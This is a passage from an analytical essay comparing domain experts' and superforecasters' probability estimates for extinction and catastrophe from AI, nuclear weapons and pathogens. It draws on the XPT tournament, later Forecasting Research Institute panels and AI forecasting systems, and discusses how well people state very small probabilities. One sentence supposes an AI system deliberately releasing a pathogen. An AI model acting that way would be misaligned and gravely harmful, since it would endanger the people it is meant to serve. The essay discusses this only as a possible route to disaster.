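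The biorisk experts' high forecast for extinction is hard to reconcile with their answers to narrower questions. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both by states and by others. The superforecasters expected slightly more, 0.15 by states and 0.038 by others. The experts also expected somewhat fewer deadly laboratory escapes by 2050, 0.5 compared with the superforecasters' 0.68.

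Williams offers two explanations. One or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to disaster. Or the experts may have been thinking of a route that no question covered, such as an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen. The dates could also explain part of the discrepancy, because the extinction question covered another fifty years.

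Natural pathogens are the only subject on which the superforecasters gave a higher chance of catastrophe than the domain experts, 1% compared with 0.85%. Astral Codex Ten argues that the groups reached similar answers wherever they had clear past data, and gives global warming and the number of health emergencies declared by the World Health Organization as further examples. That seems right for those examples but too strong as a general rule. The groups also had the same historical data on how often a natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, yet their forecasts differed by a factor of two. Several teams calculated that the historical rate implied a 20 to 24% chance of this happening by 2100. Both groups went far below that, most commonly because of modern medicine, but they disagreed about how much the world has changed. The superforecasters gave a 3.63% chance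 and the biorisk experts 8.14%.

### Nuclear forecasts from the other groups

The institute also reported nuclear forecasts from experts in other fields, specialists in existential risk generally, and 478 college graduates surveyed alongside the tournament. These groups help show how much of the gap comes from specialist knowledge.

The median probability given to a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 8% among nuclear experts, 8% among experts in other fields, and 7.24% among general risk specialists. Knowledge of nuclear weapons therefore doesn't seem to explain why the experts' median was twice the superforecasters' 4%. Nuclear experts could have passed on their views during the discussions, but the superforecasters took part in those too.

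Specialists tended to give higher probabilities of nuclear extinction. Superforecasters gave 0.074%, experts in other fields 0.19%, and nuclear experts 0.55%. The general risk specialists gave the highest median of any group, 0.7%. There were only 14 of them, too few to establish that they really differ from the nuclear experts, but their answer shows that people didn't need a career in nuclear weapons to give a high figure.

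The college graduates gave the highest figures, 10% for nuclear catastrophe and 2% for nuclear extinction. Their answers need some caution, because they didn't spend months discussing the questions and the public's figures depend heavily on how a question is worded. Still, they show that a lack of nuclear expertise isn't enough to produce a low forecast, so the superforecasters' low numbers come from something more specific to superforecasters.

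The institute also found that forecasts were highly correlated across subjects, as people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Technical knowledge of one danger can't easily explain this, since knowing how AI systems work gives nobody a reason to fear nuclear war more. The cause could be a general view of how fragile civilisation is, or a habit of choosing large or small numbers.

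### How the AI gap changes with the date

The ratio of the experts' AI risk forecasts to the superforecasters' is largest for the nearest date. For extinction, it falls from 200 for 2030 to 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100, while the gap grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. The groups therefore disagree about the timing of the risk as well as its size. Superforecasters place more than nine-tenths of the AI extinction risk they forecast by 2100 after 2050, compared with a little under two-thirds for experts.

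Karger and colleagues also report in the journal version of the study (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2025) that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not particularly extreme short-range ones. The researchers think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and who do so more freely when an embarrassing result is further off.

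An unbiased forecaster who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The medians by date are consistent with either bias or this expectation, and humanity's survival to 2030 won't show which explanation is right, because both groups thought it almost certain.

The groups could also differ because the superforecasters doubt that very capable AI will exist this century. According to Astral Codex Ten's reading of the results, both groups thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) likely by 2100, with the experts a little more confident. After the tournament, the institute tested this explanation by asking participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that change the world as profoundly. On that assumption, the median forecast for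 extinction by 2100 was 1% among 78 superforecasters and 6% among 23 AI experts.

Among the participants who answered this survey, the median tournament forecasts for AI extinction had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts. Hadshar concludes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast, to 1%, once they assumed AGI. But the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction and didn't specify a cause. The superforecasters as a whole had already given 1% for extinction from any cause in the tournament, so the 1% in the later survey may not be an increase.

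Comparing the two groups within the survey is safer because both answered the same question. Assuming AGI by 2070, their estimates of extinction by 2100 still differed by a factor of six. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts, a ratio of 2.3. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how quickly disaster would follow AGI, although extinction from other causes also becomes more likely over an extra century.

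Participants also answered the same questions under a different assumption, that AI had raised world output in some year to more than 15% above its previous peak. The superforecasters' medians didn't change. The experts' medians were lower, at 3% by 2100 and 5% by 2200, evidently because they thought such a boom less dangerous than a machine that can do any job. The two groups' medians therefore differed by a factor of three for 2100 and less than two for 2200.

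### Little movement, but similar priorities

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the full report on the tournament, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs". According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them kept their forecasts.

The groups came much closer when the question was what to do. In surveys before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants to divide three budgets among the risks:

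- an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risk;
- the time of 100 new researchers who could work effectively in many fields;
- $50 billion for avoiding catastrophic risk, in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on it.

Experts gave AI the largest share of each of the three budgets in both surveys. Superforecasters did too, except that in the closing survey they gave the largest share of the $50 billion budget to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI.

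Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the time but thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall. Their forecasts fit that reading, because the $10,000 question was about existential risk and they considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, while the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk, and they considered nuclear weapons the most likely cause of catastrophe. The difference in wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because AI had ranked first on the $50 billion question in the opening survey.

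Although the two groups' forecasts of AI extinction differed by a factor of eight, both had the same first choice for the next $10,000. The value of extra money depends on how neglected a risk is and whether money can reduce it, as well as on its probability. The superforecasters' lower forecasts would matter more to someone deciding how much to spend on these risks overall. Participants had no chance to address that decision, because every question fixed the budget.

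## Do later studies and other groups of outsiders show the same gap?

In the XPT, some of the expert medians came from very few people, and many of the experts belonged to the risk community. The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed larger groups of specialists on nuclear war, epidemics and AI, and asked superforecasters the same questions. The superforecasters again gave a much lower figure for nuclear war than the specialists did. The two groups roughly agreed on epidemics and the arrival of advanced AI.

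### Nuclear war

For the nuclear study, the institute worked with the Open Nuclear Network, which tries to prevent the use of nuclear weapons. They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median answer was 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). The groups overlapped, since a quarter of the experts gave 1% or less. But another quarter gave 18.5% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 2.3% or less.

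These experts worked on nuclear weapons policy, most often at universities and think tanks, so the gap doesn't depend on asking people whose main concern is extinction. To avoid recruiting only like-minded colleagues, the researchers asked each prospective participant to nominate two people who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. Fear of nuclear war may still have drawn some people into the profession, and recruiting from within it can't correct for that.

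The median superforecaster spent about 13 hours on the study's two surveys, compared with 7.5 for the median expert, and wrote more to explain the forecasts, so less work doesn't explain the superforecasters' low figure. The researchers also found no statistically significant differences between the groups' views on four disputed issues in nuclear strategy, including whether deterrence is fragile and whether a nuclear strike would bring retaliation.

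They also asked how particular events before 2030 would change the forecast. The median expert thought that fighting between Russia and the United States, with at least 500 deaths, would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 3.1, and the median superforecaster said 2.8. Multiplying the medians, which is only a rough guide, raises the experts' forecast from 5% to about 15% and the superforecasters' from 1% to about 3%. The experts' forecast would therefore still be about five times as high if such fighting had already happened. For a deliberate nuclear detonation that wasn't a test, the same arithmetic gives about 20% for experts and 7% for superforecasters. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a crisis would grow into mass killing.

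The superforecasters also thought most kinds of war less likely. They gave a 1.8% chance of fighting between Russia and the United States, compared with the experts' 5%, and 6.5% for fighting between India and Pakistan, compared with 20%. But they thought it more likely that new countries would acquire nuclear weapons. They gave Iran a 30% chance of doing so by 2030, compared with the experts' 25%. For any other new nuclear state, the medians were 5% among superforecasters and 1% among experts.

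The ratio of five is larger than the XPT's ratio of two for nuclear catastrophe, partly because the superforecasters' figure in the 2024 study is oddly low. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. At the same yearly rate, that is about 1.3% over the shorter period in the 2024 study. Yet the 2024 superforecasters gave only 1% for a disaster defined by about one-eightieth as many deaths. The two panels had different members and answered in different years, but a lower forecast for a less deadly disaster suggests that the superforecaster median of 1% could easily have been 2%.

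### Epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert forecast of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The institute's summary describes the superforecasters' results as similar but does not give their median.

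The XPT's groups had differed a hundredfold on extinction through an engineered pathogen. The newer result shows that the biologists don't habitually give higher numbers than superforecasters. It doesn't show that the two groups now agree about extinction, because an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is a far smaller event and only a few years away. A report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, had a similar outcome on a smaller scale. Its author estimated that a certain advance in AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave medians in a similar range.

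The groups agreed with each other, but they made the same mistake about when AI would match the virologists. Most participants in the institute's study expected this only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Based on the experts' own conditional forecasts, this should have raised their estimate from 0.3% towards 1.5%.

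In a follow-up, superforecasters and experts erred in the other direction, overestimating how many novices would succeed at laboratory work with help from AI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether AI models available in mid-2025 helped novices with this work. In the trial, 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the main tasks. The median forecast was 16% among superforecasters and 40% among virologists, with the biosecurity experts in between.

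The superforecasters came closest, though the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. The 15 participants who forecast the trial most accurately, ten of them superforecasters, didn't rate the danger very differently from the whole group. Their median probability for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all participants.

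### The AI panel

The institute's largest comparison on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys that began in 2025. Its experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. They also found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

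In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI, which it now defined as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

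The superforecasters also expected faster progress than experts did on a nearer milestone. The institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecasts were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

The next wave, in May and June, turned to harm. The table sets its main result beside the earlier ones.

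| Question (year of survey) | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 (2024) | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 people in 2028 (2025) | 0.3% | Similar | Not reported |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100 (2026) | 80% | 80% | Not reported |
| Year of AGI, if before 2100 (2026) | 2050 | 2047 | Not reported |
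| AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (2026) | 62% | 70% | 35% |

### Why the AI gap seems to close

The change of question explains a good deal. In 2022 the XPT's experts and superforecasters agreed that AGI was likely by 2100, but their forecasts of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of eight. Agreement about when AGI will arrive therefore doesn't imply agreement about how dangerous it will be. The harm question is closer to the original dispute, but its threshold of 50 deaths is very low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) says that participants were most often thinking of cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

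The wording of the AGI question may also have made the groups' forecasts more similar. Everyone was predicting how one panel would vote, so people with an unusual idea of what counts as AGI had a reason to set that idea aside. Such questions are easy to misreport. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account of an earlier question of this kind after critics pointed out that participants had been predicting other people's opinions.

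There is better evidence that the choice of experts matters, because the panel's experts also forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe of the size used in the XPT. The XPT's AI specialists had put this at 12% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the panel's experts gave 10% if AI advances rapidly up to 2030, a little below those specialists, and 2% if it advances slowly, about the same as the XPT's superforecasters (2.13%). The panel's experts were also lower on catastrophe from any cause, giving 15% by 2100 with rapid progress, compared with 20% among the XPT's experts without any such assumption.

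A panel that includes economists and policy researchers therefore seems less worried than one drawn heavily from people who work on existential risk. But the institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for these catastrophes, so we can't tell whether the panel's superforecasters gave even lower estimates.

Superforecasters' views on the size of AI's impact have also moved closer to experts' views. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked both groups how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The difference between them roughly halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters moved about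 twice as far. However, these estimates concern how much AI will matter, and someone can raise theirs while expecting the effects to be good. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

The forecasts in the table probably agree mainly because the question changed. The nuclear study also recruited broadly but still asked about mass death, and the gap remained. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people it had chosen because they disagreed about AI. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% on one side and 0.12% on the other, with no sign of convergence. To settle the matter, the institute would need to publish both groups' median extinction forecasts from a panel as broad as LEAP's.

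### The public and other forecasters

People outside a field aren't consistently more or less worried than its experts. The 401 members of the public in the 2024 study were more worried about nuclear war than the experts, as were the college graduates surveyed alongside the XPT. The public's median estimate was 10%, twice the experts', and a quarter of them gave 35% or more. In a 1997 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 11 nuclear experts and 23 interested non-experts gave almost identical median estimates, 29% and 30%, of the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2047. The public's estimates of harm from AI were well below those of both experts and superforecasters.

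Some skilled forecasters seem to give much higher odds of an AI catastrophe than the XPT's superforecasters did. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gave the example of Samotsvety, a small team with strong forecasting records on general questions, but hadn't checked whether the definitions matched. Samotsvety's members also choose one another, so they may share an outlook that a larger panel would dilute. If the difference is real, skill at forecasting doesn't lead everyone to the same low estimate.

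Forecasters with excellent records can differ widely. In March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank. The highest estimate was 0.02% and the lowest 0.000000005%, about four million times smaller. When estimates vary this much, a small panel's median depends heavily on who is on it.

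Metaculus, a public forecasting website, draws on a much larger crowd. But its users choose which questions to answer, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer those about AI disasters, which brings back the self-selection that outsiders were supposed to remove. It can also be unclear what counts as a disaster. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* compares forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market. One reader asked whether a disaster had already happened, since technology companies lost about $1 trillion in value when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became popular. The author replied that the question writers surely meant something more direct, but that two of the questions didn't explicitly exclude a loss like this.

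### AI forecasters

AI systems are the newest outsiders. They don't choose careers, so they can't have entered the field because they already believed in catastrophe. A forecasting company usually takes a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude and adds a program that guides it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which one such system, FutureSearch, estimated a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and came with 212 sources. A rival system, Preseen, estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%.

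In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest with about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. Astral Codex Ten later judged that the best AI forecasters matched or beat top humans on standard questions. It cites tests including ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to track how well language models predict real events.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* thought it unfair to compare a single model's forecast with the median of many people's forecasts, since averaging usually improves accuracy. If so, the benchmark understates the models' accuracy. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, complains of hype in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It says the institute's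 summary made superforecasters sound more confident in AI than they were, and it recommends using people and AI together.

Tetlock is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast the chance of disasters of increasing size, from a thousand deaths to the death of 10% of humanity. The smaller disasters are common enough for researchers to check those forecasts, and the results may be evidence of how accurate the forecasts of larger disasters are. In September 2026, the economist Tim Harford reported in the Financial Times that the systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Those limits are too loose to favour either side of the XPT, where the medians for 2050 were 0.73% for superforecasters and 5% for experts.

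The AI forecasters' figure for catastrophe from any cause, 8.5% by 2050, is more informative. The XPT's superforecasters gave 9% by 2100, and its experts gave 20%. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 8.5% by 2050 would become about 24% by 2100. The risk may not stay constant, but on this question the AI forecasters look closer to the experts than to the superforecasters.

Language models' forecasts shouldn't count as a third, independent opinion, because the models learn from human writing, including the books and forum posts of the risk community and the published advice of superforecasters. If people who expect disaster write more about it, the training text has the same imbalance. A system that searches the web before answering may also find the XPT's medians and start from them. Because several companies build on the same few models, two similar forecasts, such as 7% and 8.8%, may be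 closer to one opinion than to two.

Top AI forecasters also seem to make the same mistakes as top human forecasters. Both have underestimated AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, which the blog counts as another failure. Some researchers regard these underestimates as a single run of bad luck, since advances in AI tend to come together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly works badly for AI. If they are right, human and AI forecasters who rely on that method will agree on forecasts that are wrong.

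Researchers also can't get a second opinion by telling a model to adopt a different view. According to the blog, staff at the Forecasting Research Institute said that a model asked to reason like someone who expects very rapid progress just raises all its forecasts about AI, without working out what that view implies.

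## Can anyone state a very small probability reliably?

Comparing 1% with 6% assumes that forecasters can state small probabilities accurately. If some people write "3%" when they mean "unlikely", part of the gap between superforecasters and experts could come from how the two groups use numbers rather than from what they believe about the risk. A survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT suggests that such effects can be very large.

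### Percentages and odds

The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them about the same risks it had asked the tournament's participants about. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. Karger told his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, that he at first wondered whether the institute had learned anything from the tournament, since it could have just asked random people on the internet.

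The institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It showed them the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median was now 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction through AI.

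The estimate for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. Both fell even though the second survey included no new information about AI, pathogens or nuclear weapons. With a world population of eight billion, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance amounts to about 530.

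The institute changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The list of rare events may have lowered the answers. Asking for odds may have lowered them too, because people mostly see long odds in lotteries and percentages in election forecasts, where most of the numbers are between 5% and 95%. Two more surveys could separate these effects. One would use the same ten events but with percentages, and the other would ask for odds but list only common events, such as the roll of a die.

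In later work, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several people then chose the lowest number left. Karger said they might be badly calibrated, or they might just mean that the risk is very low. If they meant only that, their answer ranks extinction below the other events on the list but doesn't measure its probability. The original 5% could also have meant only that the risk was low. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. A journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and as Karger remembered it, she said she had to be an optimist and then offered about 15%.

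### Would experts and superforecasters shift too?

When Karger gave that interview in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the odds question on experts or superforecasters. The effect may well be smaller for them, because most of the XPT's experts had thought about these risks before and already had a number in mind, and superforecasters handle probabilities far more often than most graduates do.

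But even if experts were only half as sensitive as the public to the question's format, on a logarithmic scale, their median for AI extinction would fall roughly a thousandfold, from 3% to 0.003%. Anyone citing the 3% as a reason for action would then have to explain why the percentage version of the question deserves more trust.

A new question format would change the ratio between the two groups' estimates only if it affected one group more than the other. If it divided both medians by 1,000, the experts' figure for AI extinction would still be about eight times the superforecasters'. If it instead divided the superforecasters' 0.38% by 1,000 and the experts' 3% by 10,000, the medians would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, so the experts' would be slightly lower.

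The tournament's data suggest that asking for percentages was not the only thing that kept the experts' answers high. The question about AI extinction by 2030 also asked for percentages, and the medians were 0.0001% for superforecasters and 0.02% for experts. The AI experts' answers for 2030 ranged over roughly ten orders of magnitude, while nearly all of their answers for 2100 fell between one in a thousand and near certainty. They were evidently willing to write very small numbers but chose not to for 2100. The 3% may still be inaccurate, because someone might put 0.001% for "extremely unlikely" and 3% for "unlikely", but choose quite different numbers for the same two phrases if asked for odds.

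### Errors near the end of the scale

When the true percentage is close to zero, careless guesses raise the average. If the right answer is 1%, a guess can be 20 points too high but no more than one point too low. *Some notes on probability judgement* (Navarro, 2025) reproduces YouGov data in which people estimated the size of 45 groups. Transgender people make up about 1% of the population, but the median estimate was 12% and the mean 21%. For households with an income above $500,000, also about 1%, the median was 19% and the mean 26%. These are guesses about present-day facts, not forecasts, but a forecaster who is unsure about a rare event can also err much further upward than downward.

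Psychologists call this the end-of-scale effect. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, trace the name to a 2014 paper by Jonathan Baron and colleagues, who identified another reason people give overly cautious estimates. The more information people think they are missing, the further they move their estimates towards 50%. Everyone lacks information about the year 2100, so this could raise estimates of extinction risk considerably.

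Odds create a different problem because they don't have the same floor. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal compares extinction risk with the population of Tanzania. Someone who doesn't know that population can still rule out a figure larger than the world's or as small as the Vatican's, which leaves about five orders of magnitude. The probability of extinction through bioterrorism by 2050 has no such lower limit, so people can keep adding zeros. Among the superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction by 2100, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. We therefore shouldn't assume that the public's answer of 1 in 15 million was their real opinion and that 5% was the distortion.

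Rounding can lower answers as well as raise them. All five participants who gave exactly zero for extinction by 2100 were superforecasters, as were six of the seven who gave zero for AI extinction. They presumably meant that the probability was too small to bother with. Rounding to zero is harmless in conversation, but if they meant it literally, they would have to accept a bet against extinction at any odds.

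Han and Budescu discuss correcting forecasts after people have made them. A common formula is the Good Judgment Project's, which raises the odds to a power. An exponent above 1 moves a forecast away from 50%, and one below 1 moves it towards 50%. Turning the experts' 3% into the superforecasters' 0.38% takes an exponent of 1.6, and the reverse takes about 0.62. Neither value is extraordinary. Han and Budescu fitted exponents to two economists' forecasts of euro-zone inflation in the same quarter and got 0.62 and 3.91.

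A difference in how people state probabilities could therefore be large enough to explain the whole gap on AI extinction. There is no direct evidence that it does, because researchers choose the exponent by checking past forecasts against outcomes, and extinction forecasts have no outcomes to check. Using questions from the geopolitical tournaments described earlier, Baron and colleagues found that experts' combined forecasts needed less adjustment towards 0% or 100% than those of non-experts. This may not apply to extinction, but if it does, it would count against explaining the experts' 3% as reluctance to give extreme probabilities.

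### Practising on bee stings

One way to study the skill is to ask about rare events with known frequencies. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000. Her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20, and her second by a factor of 1.4.

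The comparison with lightning raised Rodriguez's estimate, whereas a list that included lightning had accompanied a huge fall in the public's estimates of extinction. So reference events don't always push estimates in the same direction. They seem to help when people know something about how the events compare. Rodriguez knew that allergies to stings are fairly common and that few people now die from lightning. It is much harder to say whether human extinction is more or less likely than a given newborn becoming president.

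Pavel Atanasov, a co-author of the 2022 proposal for existential-risk tournaments, was leading a large experiment on such questions for the institute. After a few hundred people had taken part, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger warned that this might not hold up. He hoped to work up from events with solid statistics to harder ones, such as the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning 50 years from now. The past frequency is still useful for that question, but the forecaster must also allow for changes in technology. Extinction, which has no past frequency, would still be a large step from there.

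### Why ordinary scoring doesn't teach the skill

The Brier score barely separates a forecast of 1% from one of 6%, or the two groups' medians for AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%. If the true probability is 3%, a forecast of 0.38% adds (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, to the expected penalty. A forecast of 60% for an event with a true probability of 50% adds 0.01, nearly 15 times as much. Forecasters trying to move up a leaderboard therefore have more reason to improve their mid-range forecasts than their very low ones.

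The logarithmic score that Karger and colleagues proposed penalizes errors in small probabilities more heavily. With natural logarithms, saying 0.38% when the truth is 3% worsens the score by an average of 0.036, compared with 0.020 for saying 60% when the truth is 50%. But on 97 questions out of 100 the event doesn't happen, and the forecaster who said 0.38% scores slightly better than the one who correctly said 3%, so the first forecaster would learn of the mistake only from the other three questions.

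A large enough set of questions would eventually reveal the difference between probabilities of 3% and 0.38%. If 100 independent risks each had a 3% probability, the chance that none would come about would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. If each had a 0.38% probability, the chance would be 68%. Seeing none of the 100 come about would therefore favour the lower figure by about 14 to 1, while a single risk that doesn't come about favours it by only 1.03 to 1.

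Nobody has a set of 100 independent risks that resemble extinction from AI. The outcomes of questions about wars or new technologies also tend to be correlated, so 100 of these questions may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

The people who developed superforecasting don't claim to have solved this. In 2022 the risk theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his co-authors criticised the programme for presenting tournaments as a way to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that their goal had been to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required questions that resolve quickly, and had never been to assess extreme risks. They saw the two approaches as complementary. Superforecasters try to identify real events with few false alarms, while Taleb would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a disaster.

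When Karger and colleagues designed the methods behind the XPT, they similarly conceded that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk. Superforecasters may still be good at stating very small probabilities, but neither they nor the experts earned their standing by doing so.

### Adding up and averaging

Even if every individual forecast were sound, the medians could be misleading. The clearest example is that the superforecasters' medians for extinction from separate causes add up to about 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause is 1%.

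The mismatch could arise even if everyone was consistent. If three people each give 0.9% to a different cause of extinction and 0.05% to each of the other two, all three should give a total of 1%. But the median for each cause is 0.05%, and the three medians add up to only 0.15%.

This probably isn't the main explanation for the XPT, because participants who were more worried about one risk tended to be more worried about the others. If participants fell in the same order from least to most worried on every risk, and each person's figures added up, the medians would add up too. Causes without a question of their own may account for some of the remaining 0.53%, but to account for all of it, they would have to be more dangerous together than AI. Superforecasters may also have chosen 1% as a conveniently small number when asked about extinction in general, and thought in finer detail when asked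 about particular causes. Finding out would require checking each participant's answers against one another.

The experts' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and natural pathogens add up to 4.56%, about three-quarters of their 6% estimate for extinction from all causes. The four medians come from different specialists, which makes the sum even rougher. Taken at face value, the experts' sum is almost ten times the superforecasters' sum, while their estimate for all causes is six times as high. The size of the gap depends partly on whether people consider extinction as a whole or one cause at a time.

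A reader who wants a single figure has to choose how to average the two groups' forecasts. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by two, and the geometric mean is the square root of their product.

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 2.45% | 3.5% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 1.07% | 1.69% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.20% | 0.31% |
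| Engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.51% |

For AI, the arithmetic mean is about 1.6 times the geometric mean. For engineered pathogens, it is five times the geometric mean because the two forecasts are further apart. If the superforecasters had put AI extinction a hundred times lower, at 0.0038%, the arithmetic mean would have dropped only from 1.69% to 1.50%, and the geometric mean from 1.07% to 0.11%.

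The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks that one of the two figures is correct and that each is equally likely to be. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks that both groups are estimating the same number and tend to miss it by similar factors in either direction. Karger resists averaging altogether because it implies that the truth lies between the two groups' figures. Both medians could be too high if people generally overstate tiny probabilities.

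### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

There is also an argument that very low estimates are usually too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure applies only if the report's argument is sound. A reader should also allow for the chance that it contains a mistake:

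P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a probability of one in a thousand if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, and the overall probability is just over that. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

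Arguments probably fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Simple mistakes are common even when lives depend on the answer. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases, and roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

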